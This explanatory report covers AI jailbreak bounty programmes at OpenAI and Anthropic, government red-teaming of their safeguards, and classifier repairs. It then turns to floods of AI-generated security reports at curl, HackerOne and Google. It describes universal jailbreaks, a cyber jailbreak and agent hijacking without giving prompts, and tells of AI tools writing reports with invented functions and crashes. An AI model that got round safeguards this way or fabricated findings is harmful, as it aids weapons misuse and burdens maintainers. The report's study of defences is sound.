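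The first three versions of OpenAI's bounty promised the main reward only to the first success. Both 2025 versions also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. OpenAI dropped that prize in 2026 and now offers smaller awards for "partial wins" at its discretion. The answers are just as useful to an attacker if they took several prompts to get, so a researcher can now have a dangerous finding with no fixed reward for it. But ten separate prompts may not help with an eleventh question, so paying less for them is reasonable.

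Applicants to OpenAI's bounty give their name, affiliation and experience, and the first version also asked for a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invites people from a vetted list. Some vetting makes sense when the company is asking people to extract information that could help build a weapon. But OpenAI hasn't published its criteria, and a talented newcomer may have no record to show.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results, such as the number of participants, successful prompts or payments. In July, it doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 with 18 days of testing left, which weakly suggests that no one had yet won the prize, since it was originally reserved for the first success. But the July announcement doesn't repeat the "first" condition, so OpenAI may have dropped it. OpenAI tells only participants about later changes in scope, so outsiders can't confirm which newer models the programme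 covers.

### Anthropic's programme and its results

Anthropic began earlier and has published more. Its *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) invited researchers to attack unreleased safeguards for rewards of up to $15,000. The safeguards were an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss.

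Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one, about 16 hours each, and none succeeded.

That result is good but limited. If successes arrive at a constant rate, seeing none in 3,000 hours shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks. At one success per 1,000 hours, a $15,000 reward would pay only $15 per hour of searching, which may not attract the best people for long.

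In February 2025, Anthropic ran a second challenge on a demonstration version of Claude, with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two several separate jailbreaks. A pass-or-fail test for a single universal prompt would have recorded one or perhaps two successes and left out the other teams' jailbreaks.

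Anthropic had changed both the system and the test, so the two results don't show that the safeguards got worse. But they show why one unsuccessful search for a universal jailbreak shouldn't reassure anyone for long. Anthropic opened another bounty in May 2025, again for classifiers it hadn't released. The maximum reward was $25,000, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices.

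The present programme, under terms dated March 2026, runs all year and covers biological threats. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Participants get free access to a test model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced model. The sliding scale handles partial success better than a single pass mark, but Anthropic doesn't disclose the grading rubric, so researchers can't predict what a jailbreak is worth or check the decision. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published participant numbers or payments for this programme.

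### Repairing a safeguard

If a participant submits a prompt that gets the model to answer every question on the list, staff first run it many times on the same version of the model to measure how often it works. They then write variants that use the same method with different wording and on dangerous questions that weren't on the list. They train the classifier on some of these variants and keep the rest to test whether it blocks attacks it wasn't trained on.

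Developers also have to measure false refusals, where the safeguards block a harmless request. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, ten of them dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand would stop nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. A change that catches the last dangerous request can therefore be a bad repair if it doubles the false refusals.

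Once the numbers look acceptable, the original reporter or another tester attacks the repaired system. The company should keep the prompt and its variants and rerun them on every later model and classifier, because retraining for another purpose can bring the failure back.

Published measurements are rare. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. These figures describe the whole defence, so they don't show how well Anthropic repaired any particular reported flaw.

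The best account of a single repair concerns a narrow cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

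According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The repair therefore took at most 18 days from the government's order, though Anthropic doesn't say when it first saw Amazon's report.

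Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but gives no figure. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic found a better way to recognise the attack or simply made the filter stricter. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose harmless question is wrongly blocked may still get an answer. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and a different technique could succeed more often.

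Anthropic says the flaw gave attackers almost nothing, because every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic is judging its own product, but other researchers could check the claim if they had Amazon's report. Anthropic's draft scale scores a cyber jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores, and the Amazon finding would probably have received that rating.

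In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a similar scale for use across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then. Both scales cover cyberattacks, so participants in the biology bounties can't use either one to check a grade.

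### What government testers found

Government institutes get much better access than bounty participants. From May to August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's biological safeguards for universal jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers' access included unreleased safeguards, models without some of their usual protections, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's misuse-monitoring systems. OpenAI also switched off the account bans that would have stopped an ordinary attacker.

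AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI then measured its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. The teams met about once a week and repeated the cycle of attack and repair. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the safeguards, and developing them set off many moderation flags. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user long before that user succeeded.

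OpenAI doesn't say how long any of these repairs took, but it says it took no more than one business day to fix two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't use these conventional security flaws. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and could take control of the computer the agent was using, with a success rate of about 50%. This finding would have been borderline under the 50% rule in OpenAI's later safety bounty.

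The one-day repair is weak evidence of how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed, because OpenAI could break the attack by fixing the conventional flaws without making the model any harder to hijack. Retraining a classifier and checking its false refusals normally takes longer, and sometimes even that isn't enough. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for the one attack would have left related attacks open. Anthropic doesn't say how long the restructuring took.

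Google has argued that content problems need long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience supports both positions. It blocked Amazon's narrow technique in less than three weeks, but the universal jailbreak required a new design. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks will tend to attract reports that require this kind of redesign, so even a few valid reports can occupy engineers for a long time.

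### Secrecy and independent scrutiny

OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic lets participants disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may keep and publish their submissions indefinitely.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of the most dangerous questions in biology would help an attacker. A working prompt could extract dangerous answers before the company blocks it, and a variant might still work afterwards or on another company's model. Publishing the prompt also wouldn't help the people at risk protect themselves, since they have no patch to install.

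The reasons for withholding jailbreak prompts don't justify keeping the results secret. Knowing how many universal jailbreaks a company received, how serious they were or how long the repairs took wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Companies can share results without releasing the winning prompts, as Anthropic did after its February 2025 challenge. They also have an incentive to rate jailbreaks as minor, since they advertise how well their models resist attack. A participant who disagrees with the rating has no independent expert to appeal to and can't take the evidence elsewhere.

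Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in loosening NDAs, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, but the narrower NDAs they propose would still keep the most dangerous details secret, including full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed, and could warn governments and other affected companies at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want public grading rubrics and an appeal to an independent expert.

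They overstate the problem when they write that researchers outside the private programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, since Anthropic publishes email addresses for jailbreak reports. Their better complaint is that a mailbox doesn't guarantee a reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak and included partly redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

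The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined how to run such programmes in September 2025. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the work as a test of how far cybersecurity methods apply to AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the two bodies distinguish between bounty and disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses, and draw partly on AISI's experience of judging a public competition.

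Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports their advice to define the scope clearly, look for weaknesses internally before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warn that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They leave open how public such programmes should be.

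Anthropic has since tried a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay. They attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5, though the risk is also different. Defenders can use published research on cyberattacks to protect their systems, while a published method for extracting weapons advice helps the public much less. That is a reason to publish fewer details about biological jailbreaks, but not to require an NDA from researchers who report them.

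Third-party competitions also provide evidence. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company reopened its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Gray Swan also tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions (TechCrunch, relayed in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*). Such tests can compare models without anyone publishing a dangerous prompt, but only OpenAI and Anthropic can disclose how quickly they fix the jailbreaks that participants report privately.

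## Sorting automated reports at curl, HackerOne and Google

In 2026 the open-source project curl, the bounty platform HackerOne and Google each changed how they handle security reports, because people using AI tools were sending more than staff could check. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January. HackerOne began closing some reports automatically in the summer, and Google's open-source bounty stopped accepting reports of product flaws on 1 October. The jailbreak bounties avoid this problem by choosing who may take part.

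### The end of curl's bounty

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Other developers build its library, libcurl, into their own products, so it runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, started a bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), he counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source projects.

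The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Many of the bad reports were "AI slop", text that a language model had written and the sender hadn't checked. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) shows one that attributed the problem to a function that doesn't exist and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened. A maintainer has to check such claims before rejecting them, which can take much longer than generating them.

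Seven curl maintainers were handling three or four security reports a week in September 2025, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several maintainers. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, bringing the year's total to twenty, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). None of the seven identified a vulnerability, though some described real bugs.

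Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January to remove the incentive for sending invented reports. People had suggested charging a small fee for each report instead. He decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would turn away some people with real findings.

AI tools were also producing good reports by then, which a rule against AI-written reports would have rejected along with the slop. In the second week of December 2025, two of curl's six new reports were clearly slop, but researchers had used AI-powered tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication (Stenberg, 2025, *Daniel's week*, December 13). When the bounty closed, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to Swedish press coverage cited in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026).

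The Internet Bug Bounty itself paused new reports in March 2026. SecurityWeek attributes the pause to an influx of AI-assisted research.

### How the cost of sorting grows

If *n* reports arrive, a share *p* of them are valid, and each takes *t* hours to check, sorting them takes *nt* hours, or *t*/*p* hours per valid report. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative. If 1,000 reports arrive, 5% are valid and each takes half an hour to check, sorting takes 500 hours, or 10 hours per valid report. A fall in the valid share from 15% to 5%, roughly what curl saw, triples the hours per valid report even if the number of reports stays the same.

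A hypothetical filter keeps 95% of valid reports and rejects 90% of invalid ones. The table shows how it would sort 1,000 reports when few are valid and when half are.

| | 5% valid | 50% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting time without the filter | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| Reports left after filtering | 142.5 | 525 |
| Sorting time with the filter | about 71 hours | about 263 hours |
| Valid reports lost | 2.5 | 25 |
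| Hours saved per valid report lost | about 170 | 9.5 |

When few reports are valid, the filter saves over 85% of the work and loses very few valid reports. When half are valid, it saves less than half the work and loses ten times as many valid reports. A team that tuned its filter when most reports were invalid should therefore test it again once the reports improve. The losses may also be worse than these figures, because a filter is most likely to reject reports that look unusual, including those that describe a new kind of attack.

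A backlog grows whenever reports arrive faster than the team can sort them. Suppose the analysts have a total of 40 hours a week and each report takes half an hour to sort, so they can sort 80 a week. If 100 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After a year it contains 1,040 reports, and a new report waits 13 weeks before anyone opens it. The flaws stay unfixed while reports wait, so more people find them and send in duplicates, which makes the backlog grow faster.

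A team with slightly more capacity than it needs can still have a long queue, because reports come in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with one analyst, random arrivals and varying handling times, the average number of reports waiting is ρ²/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the analyst's capacity in use. On average, about three reports are waiting when ρ is 80%, and about 18 when it is 95%.

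Producing a report costs much less than reviewing it. In his talk, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost about $128,000, or $36 per finding, compared with 9 cents to produce each one. The company was scanning its own code, so it had a reason to limit the number of findings. Someone who scans another organisation's code and submits the results has less reason to do so, because they don't pay for the review.

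### Better reports, and more of them

When curl ended its bounty, it also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. GitHub emailed the full text of each private report and did not let the team publish rejected reports. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Daniel Stenberg says in his blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, that the number of reports had fallen substantially by then. He wasn't sure whether this was because the rewards had ended or because senders hadn't yet found the new address.

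The fall didn't last. In the second week of April, curl received seven reports, and its rate for the year so far was a little over double the 2025 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, April 11). By late May, according to Stenberg (2026, *The pressure*), it was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

But Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as saying in April that slop reports were "gone" and that the project was instead getting a growing number of very good ones, almost all made with the help of AI. He mainly credited better tools, since HackerOne had done almost nothing new that could explain the change. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, other widely used open-source projects, reported the same thing.

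Better reports can take longer to sort. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist by searching the code. If the report describes a real bug and includes a program that triggers it, she has to work out whether an attacker could gain anything from the bug. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days and the better ones take longer, while the fix is usually quick. So *n*, *p* and *t* can all rise together.

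If each report takes four person-hours, for example, the three or four a week that curl received in September 2025 would take about 14 hours a week. For a stretch in October 2026, curl received about ten new reports a day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, October 24). Handling reports at that rate would take 280 hours a week, or seven people working full time. The security team had seven members in 2025, and they also had to maintain curl.

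In July the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. Organisations that assign their own CVE identifiers, as curl does, must reply within 72 hours in some critical cases, but no such case came up. When the month ended, Stenberg didn't know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he thought it unlikely.

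A pause like this helps exhausted people recover, but it postpones most of the work because the flaws remain for others to find. On 9 October, curl had 24 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for one release cycle (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, October 9). One was serious enough for the team to schedule the release earlier than planned.

### Handling minor flaws in public

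On 26 October, curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities openly on GitHub, while those rated high or critical stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes the change as a survival measure for maintainers who are close to their limit. Over the past few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of reports were below high severity, so most of the work now happens in public.

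Stenberg says each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share the work by commenting on severity, checking fixes and looking for related mistakes before a release instead of after it. He says every report starts with a label marking it for assessment, and anyone can object to the team's verdict.

The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix. Researchers might also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it, but Stenberg considers this unlikely because they almost never understate their findings.

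Secrecy also protects users less when many people run the same tools. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen people report the same flaw several days in a row. He says projects are dropping embargoes for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone else may publish the flaw the next day. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) adds that working in secret is slow and can delay the patch.

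Both arguments apply best to minor flaws in software with many outside contributors. A company like OpenAI can't share the work of sorting reports with outsiders in the same way, because they can't see most of its code or check whether leaked text belongs to a real user.

### HackerOne's automatic closures

Tony Lee, HackerOne's operations chief, describes the company's response in *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), a post he published in May and updated in November. The post's timeline and figures cover the whole platform, which hosts programmes for many organisations, including Anthropic and curl. They don't describe the bounty for flaws in HackerOne's own products.

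| Period in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| February | AI-driven volume began |
| April to June | Stricter requirements on researchers' track records, new conduct rules, and software that sends the most critical reports to analysts first |
| July to September | Identity checks for paid programmes, automatic closure of clear-cut reports, and more analysts |
| October onwards | More control for customers over who can submit and how much |

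curl was already receiving AI slop through HackerOne in 2025, so Lee's description of January 2026 as part of the "human-only submission era" can't be literally true. Seth Larson, who sorts reports for several open-source projects, was complaining about hallucinated reports in December 2024, according to ITPro. February 2026 is better understood as the month when AI-written reports became a problem across HackerOne.

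The third quarter of 2026 was HackerOne's busiest on record, with 2.3 times as many reports as a year earlier. In October the company triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as in the previous October. Triage therefore appears to have roughly kept pace with arrivals, although the two figures cover different periods. HackerOne says it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October. Lee gives no figure for the backlog or for how long less severe reports wait.

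AI agents now handle close to half of all reports. They close reports they classify as spam, duplicate, not applicable or merely informative. If the researcher comments on a closed report, it goes to a person. The company running the programme can also reopen any report.

HackerOne says the agents are "matching or beating" its human analysts on these simpler decisions, but it doesn't publish an error rate. A single accuracy figure wouldn't show how many valid reports the agents close, which is the number that matters. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 reports are valid. A program that closed every report would be right 95% of the time and miss every vulnerability. If the agents closed 500 reports and were wrong about 1% of them, they would lose five of the 50 valid reports.

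Human analysts are also not a very reassuring standard, since they wrongly closed reports from Rehberger and Uzonyi. If HackerOne measures its agents against past human verdicts, an agent that repeats the analysts' mistakes will look accurate. Lee doesn't explain how the company decides which verdict was correct.

A controlled test would avoid this. HackerOne could take a random sample of reports that the agents had closed, mix in some that people had handled, and have experts judge them all without seeing the earlier verdicts. Finding no valid report among 300 automatic closures would suggest an error rate below about 1%, but even a 1% rate can be too high when valid reports are rare, so the sample would have to be larger. HackerOne says it expanded automatic closure gradually and only after the agents had beaten its baseline, so it presumably already has some of this data.

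Bachmeyer doubts that AI can check reports, since the model checking a report may be as likely to make things up as the model that wrote it. This is a good argument against using a model that only reads the text. It is weaker against an agent that runs the attack in a test environment, because a made-up crash won't happen there, however convincing the description. But a successful run only shows that the bug exists, and someone still has to decide whether it is a security problem.

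### Google's pause

Google's open-source bounty covers software Google publishes, including the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. It used to pay $500 to $7,500 for product vulnerabilities in the most important projects, according to a March 2025 copy of Google's *OSS VRP* page.

Google first asked for better evidence. In March 2026 it said that too many AI-generated reports invented how an attacker could trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes Google as announcing only stricter proof requirements, though the article presents this as a ban on AI-generated reports. In a longer quotation in Briefly's article of the same title, Google requires either a merged patch or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz for certain tiers of project. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that feeds open-source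 programs large numbers of unexpected inputs to make them fail.

About six months later, Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities in the programme. Markovic quotes Google as saying that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" of them were not valid. The stricter proof requirement evidently hadn't solved the problem, though it never applied to every project.

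The pause doesn't affect reports sent before 1 October. Google may still accept reports of some flaws that affect its cloud products through its cloud bounty, and it directs other researchers to its remaining programmes. One of these pays for security improvements to Google's open-source projects, so the researcher has to contribute a change instead of only describing a problem. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

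Google's response is the most restrictive of the three. curl stopped paying for reports but still accepts them, and HackerOne at least processes reports before closing them. A researcher who finds a valid flaw in one of Google's smaller projects may now have to look for another programme that will accept it, if one exists. Google hasn't published how many reports it received or how many were valid, so outsiders can't judge whether it needed to be this restrictive.

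### Why Google and curl disagree about quality

Google's complaint seems to contradict Stenberg's account, and timing alone doesn't explain the difference. On 22 October, three weeks after Google's pause, Stenberg repeated that slop had been practically gone since spring. He also said that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent.

A better explanation is that they mean different things by a valid report. In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that ask to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

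| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The fix proposed in the last finding would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified something worth fixing, but 40 (89%) weren't vulnerabilities. Stenberg said the reports were high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The vast majority of the same reports could fairly count as invalid under a bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities. Google's March statement supports this reading, since Google complained about bugs with little security impact as well as invented ones.

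This batch doesn't represent all reports. curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it would have confirmed more of the 45 a year earlier. Among the reports it received earlier in 2026, about 43% described ordinary bugs, and the confirmed share was higher than 11%. But another review gave a similar result. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl's code and listed 22 issues. By 12 June, curl had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, June 12).

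Bugs are hard to distinguish from vulnerabilities in a library like libcurl, which has so many options that AI tools can keep finding new combinations that misbehave. Some of these combinations would never occur in a real application. Others fail every time, so a developer would notice immediately. Calling these bugs vulnerabilities creates work outside curl, because each new CVE makes security teams around the world check whether they need to update.

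Rewards probably explain part of the difference too. Google was offering thousands of dollars and curl nothing, and someone who sends a hundred unchecked reports to a paid programme might win a reward for one of them. Reports to curl did fall when the money stopped, but money can't be the only cause. The number rose again within weeks, and by March Stenberg noted that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward since curl began announcing it in its security.txt file. HackerOne's figures for the year before the bounty closed also show that reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which paid bounties too, stayed flat or fell slightly while those to curl rose sharply.

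Google's programme and curl may also attract different people. Security firms that want to show what their tools can do are likely to test them on well-known code like curl's, and they have a reputation to protect. Google's programme covers many projects, and someone with an automated scanner can run it on all of them. This is a guess, because neither has published who sends the reports.

The different meanings of "valid" probably account for most of the disagreement. Google could settle the question by publishing a breakdown of its rejected reports into invented flaws, harmless bugs and duplicates. The breakdown would also affect the choice of controls, because a requirement to run the attack filters out invented flaws but not harmless bugs. Rejecting a harmless bug as a security report still leaves the work of fixing it. Eleven of the bugs from Anthropic's scan were still open two weeks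 after the batch arrived.

### Controls that limit who can report

HackerOne programmes can require researchers to have a good record before they submit anything. HackerOne also uses past results to tell an experienced researcher from a new account that only forwards a tool's output. Such requirements disadvantage newcomers, who can't build a record if nobody reads their first report. Stenberg says the reputation system and the other available settings weren't enough to protect curl in 2025. Sending new accounts' reports to a slower queue is fairer than refusing them, as long as someone reads that queue.

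Identity checks stop people from opening a new account each time they are banned or reach a limit. They don't show whether a report is right, and they exclude researchers who need to stay anonymous, for example because their employer or government might punish them. HackerOne requires identity checks only for paid programmes. That is a sensible compromise, but it helps anonymous researchers only if the company they want to report to still has an unpaid programme. Anthropic closed its unpaid programme to new reports in May, so anonymous researchers now have to report to it another way.

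Limits on the number of reports make senders choose their best findings. In October curl limited each contributor, whether or not they use AI, to two open pull requests (proposed code changes) at a time. Pull requests also have to pass about 200 automated checks before anyone needs to look at them. Stenberg would like a similar rate limit for security reports. Under such a limit, a researcher who has carefully confirmed ten flaws would have to hold some back while users remain exposed. A programme could reduce these delays by raising the limit after each valid report.

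### Controls on evidence and rewards

Asking for a program that triggers the reported flaw used to be a strong filter, because writing one took skill and time. Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". The requirement still helps, since an analyst can run the program instead of reading hundreds of lines of explanation. But many of Anthropic's 45 findings came with working demonstrations and still weren't vulnerabilities.

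Each kind of proof also has drawbacks. OSS-Fuzz is good at finding inputs that crash a program, but a missing permission check doesn't cause a crash. Google accepted a merged patch instead, but a maintainer must have time to review it, and the public change may reveal the flaw before users can update. Proving a flaw in an AI model takes repeated attempts, which cost an independent researcher money and may break the provider's terms.

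Lower rewards discourage careless reports but also reduce the income of careful researchers. Google reduced some rewards for individual reports in Android and Chrome in 2026 while expecting to pay more in total, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. That can make sense if AI has made ordinary flaws easier to find. Curl kept receiving valid reports after it ended its rewards. By mid-November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as in the almost seven years it ran its bounty. Better tools are probably the reason, so the figure isn't evidence that rewards are useless. A less famous project might get far fewer reports without them.

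curl also bans people who send slop and ridicules them in public. ITPro reports that one of them said this had "ruined" his professional life. After a long discussion with him, Stenberg wrote that such people are often ordinary humans whom AI has misled, but he continued to defend the practice as one of the better ways to get the message across. Publishing rejected reports is useful because it lets outsiders check the team's decisions. Ridicule is harder to justify, since a beginner who is fairly sure she has found a flaw may decide that being wrong is too risky. curl's current disclosure policy handles this better. It asks reporters to explain the issue briefly in their own words, and promises a reason for every rejection.

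### Duplicates and appeals

HackerOne found that programmes covering open-source code received especially large numbers of duplicate reports, because several people were scanning the same code with AI tools. Software can group these reports, but it may merge reports of two flaws that look alike and have different causes. The second flaw may then stay unfixed, and its reporter earns nothing.

The usual rule of paying only the first reporter makes this worse. Suppose two researchers find the same flaw at the same time with the same tool. One forwards the output immediately, while the other spends two days confirming that an attacker could use the flaw. The researcher who didn't check gets the reward. Programmes can avoid this by paying for the first report that contains enough evidence to act on.

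Duplicate reports can also be useful. If five people find a flaw in one week, an attacker has probably found it too, or soon will. Bachmeyer suggests treating duplicates as a sign that a project should end the embargo and speed up the fix.

Appeals can recover some of the valid reports that the other controls reject. At curl, a researcher who disagrees with a verdict can object in public, or go to the wider CVE programme if the project refuses to assign an identifier. Stenberg records the first such dispute in February 2026, over a report then two months old. One reason curl can't simply dismiss every low-severity vulnerability is that someone else would then assign the CVE.

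On HackerOne, a researcher can contest an automatic closure just by commenting on the closed report. People who report a flaw once and move on may not notice the closure or know that they can contest it. Commenting is also easy to automate. If researchers contest 50 out of 500 automatic closures and each takes half an hour to review, the reviews take 25 hours. If their AI agents contest all 500, the reviews take 250 hours, and HackerOne's analysts have to do all the work that automatic closure was meant to save.

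## Anthropic's reports to open-source projects and the slow pace of repair

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and reports what they find to the maintainers. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. The 45 findings that curl received later that month came from one of Anthropic's scanning services. A single project sees only a small part of the process, but Anthropic publishes a dashboard that counts findings at each stage, from the model's first output to the patch.

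### From model output to patch

On the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for findings that Claude made between November 2025 and 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 |
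| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is a crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic sends some candidates to six outside security firms. A firm tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is a real bug, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. The findings Anthropic has since published include a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let anyone read a site's database without logging in.

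The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers won't necessarily fix that many. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure includes duplicates and bugs that a project is unlikely to fix. A bug may be in code that attackers can't normally reach, or the project may never have promised to protect against that kind of attack. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, points out that maintainers are the ones who can judge this. curl's maintainers, for example, accepted only five of their 45 findings as vulnerabilities.

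Fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had gone to maintainers through the firms, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. It sent another 3,225 findings without outside review, sometimes because maintainers had asked it to. These make up 63% of its 5,087 reports and may include false positives, so not all of the reports are confirmed vulnerabilities.

Anthropic keeps the details of each finding private while its disclosure window is open, but it publishes a hash of each one, 7,349 in all. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Anyone with the document can recompute the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the document from it. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, outsiders can check that it hasn't changed the description or severity rating since listing the hash. They can't check when Claude found the flaw, because that date comes from Anthropic's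 own records and may be earlier than the listing.

### Why 12% is not a final repair rate

Many of the 5,087 reports are recent, so their disclosure windows are open and maintainers may still fix the flaws. Anthropic also counts only the patches it knows about. A maintainer can fix a bug without replying to the report or publishing an advisory, and Anthropic may not notice.

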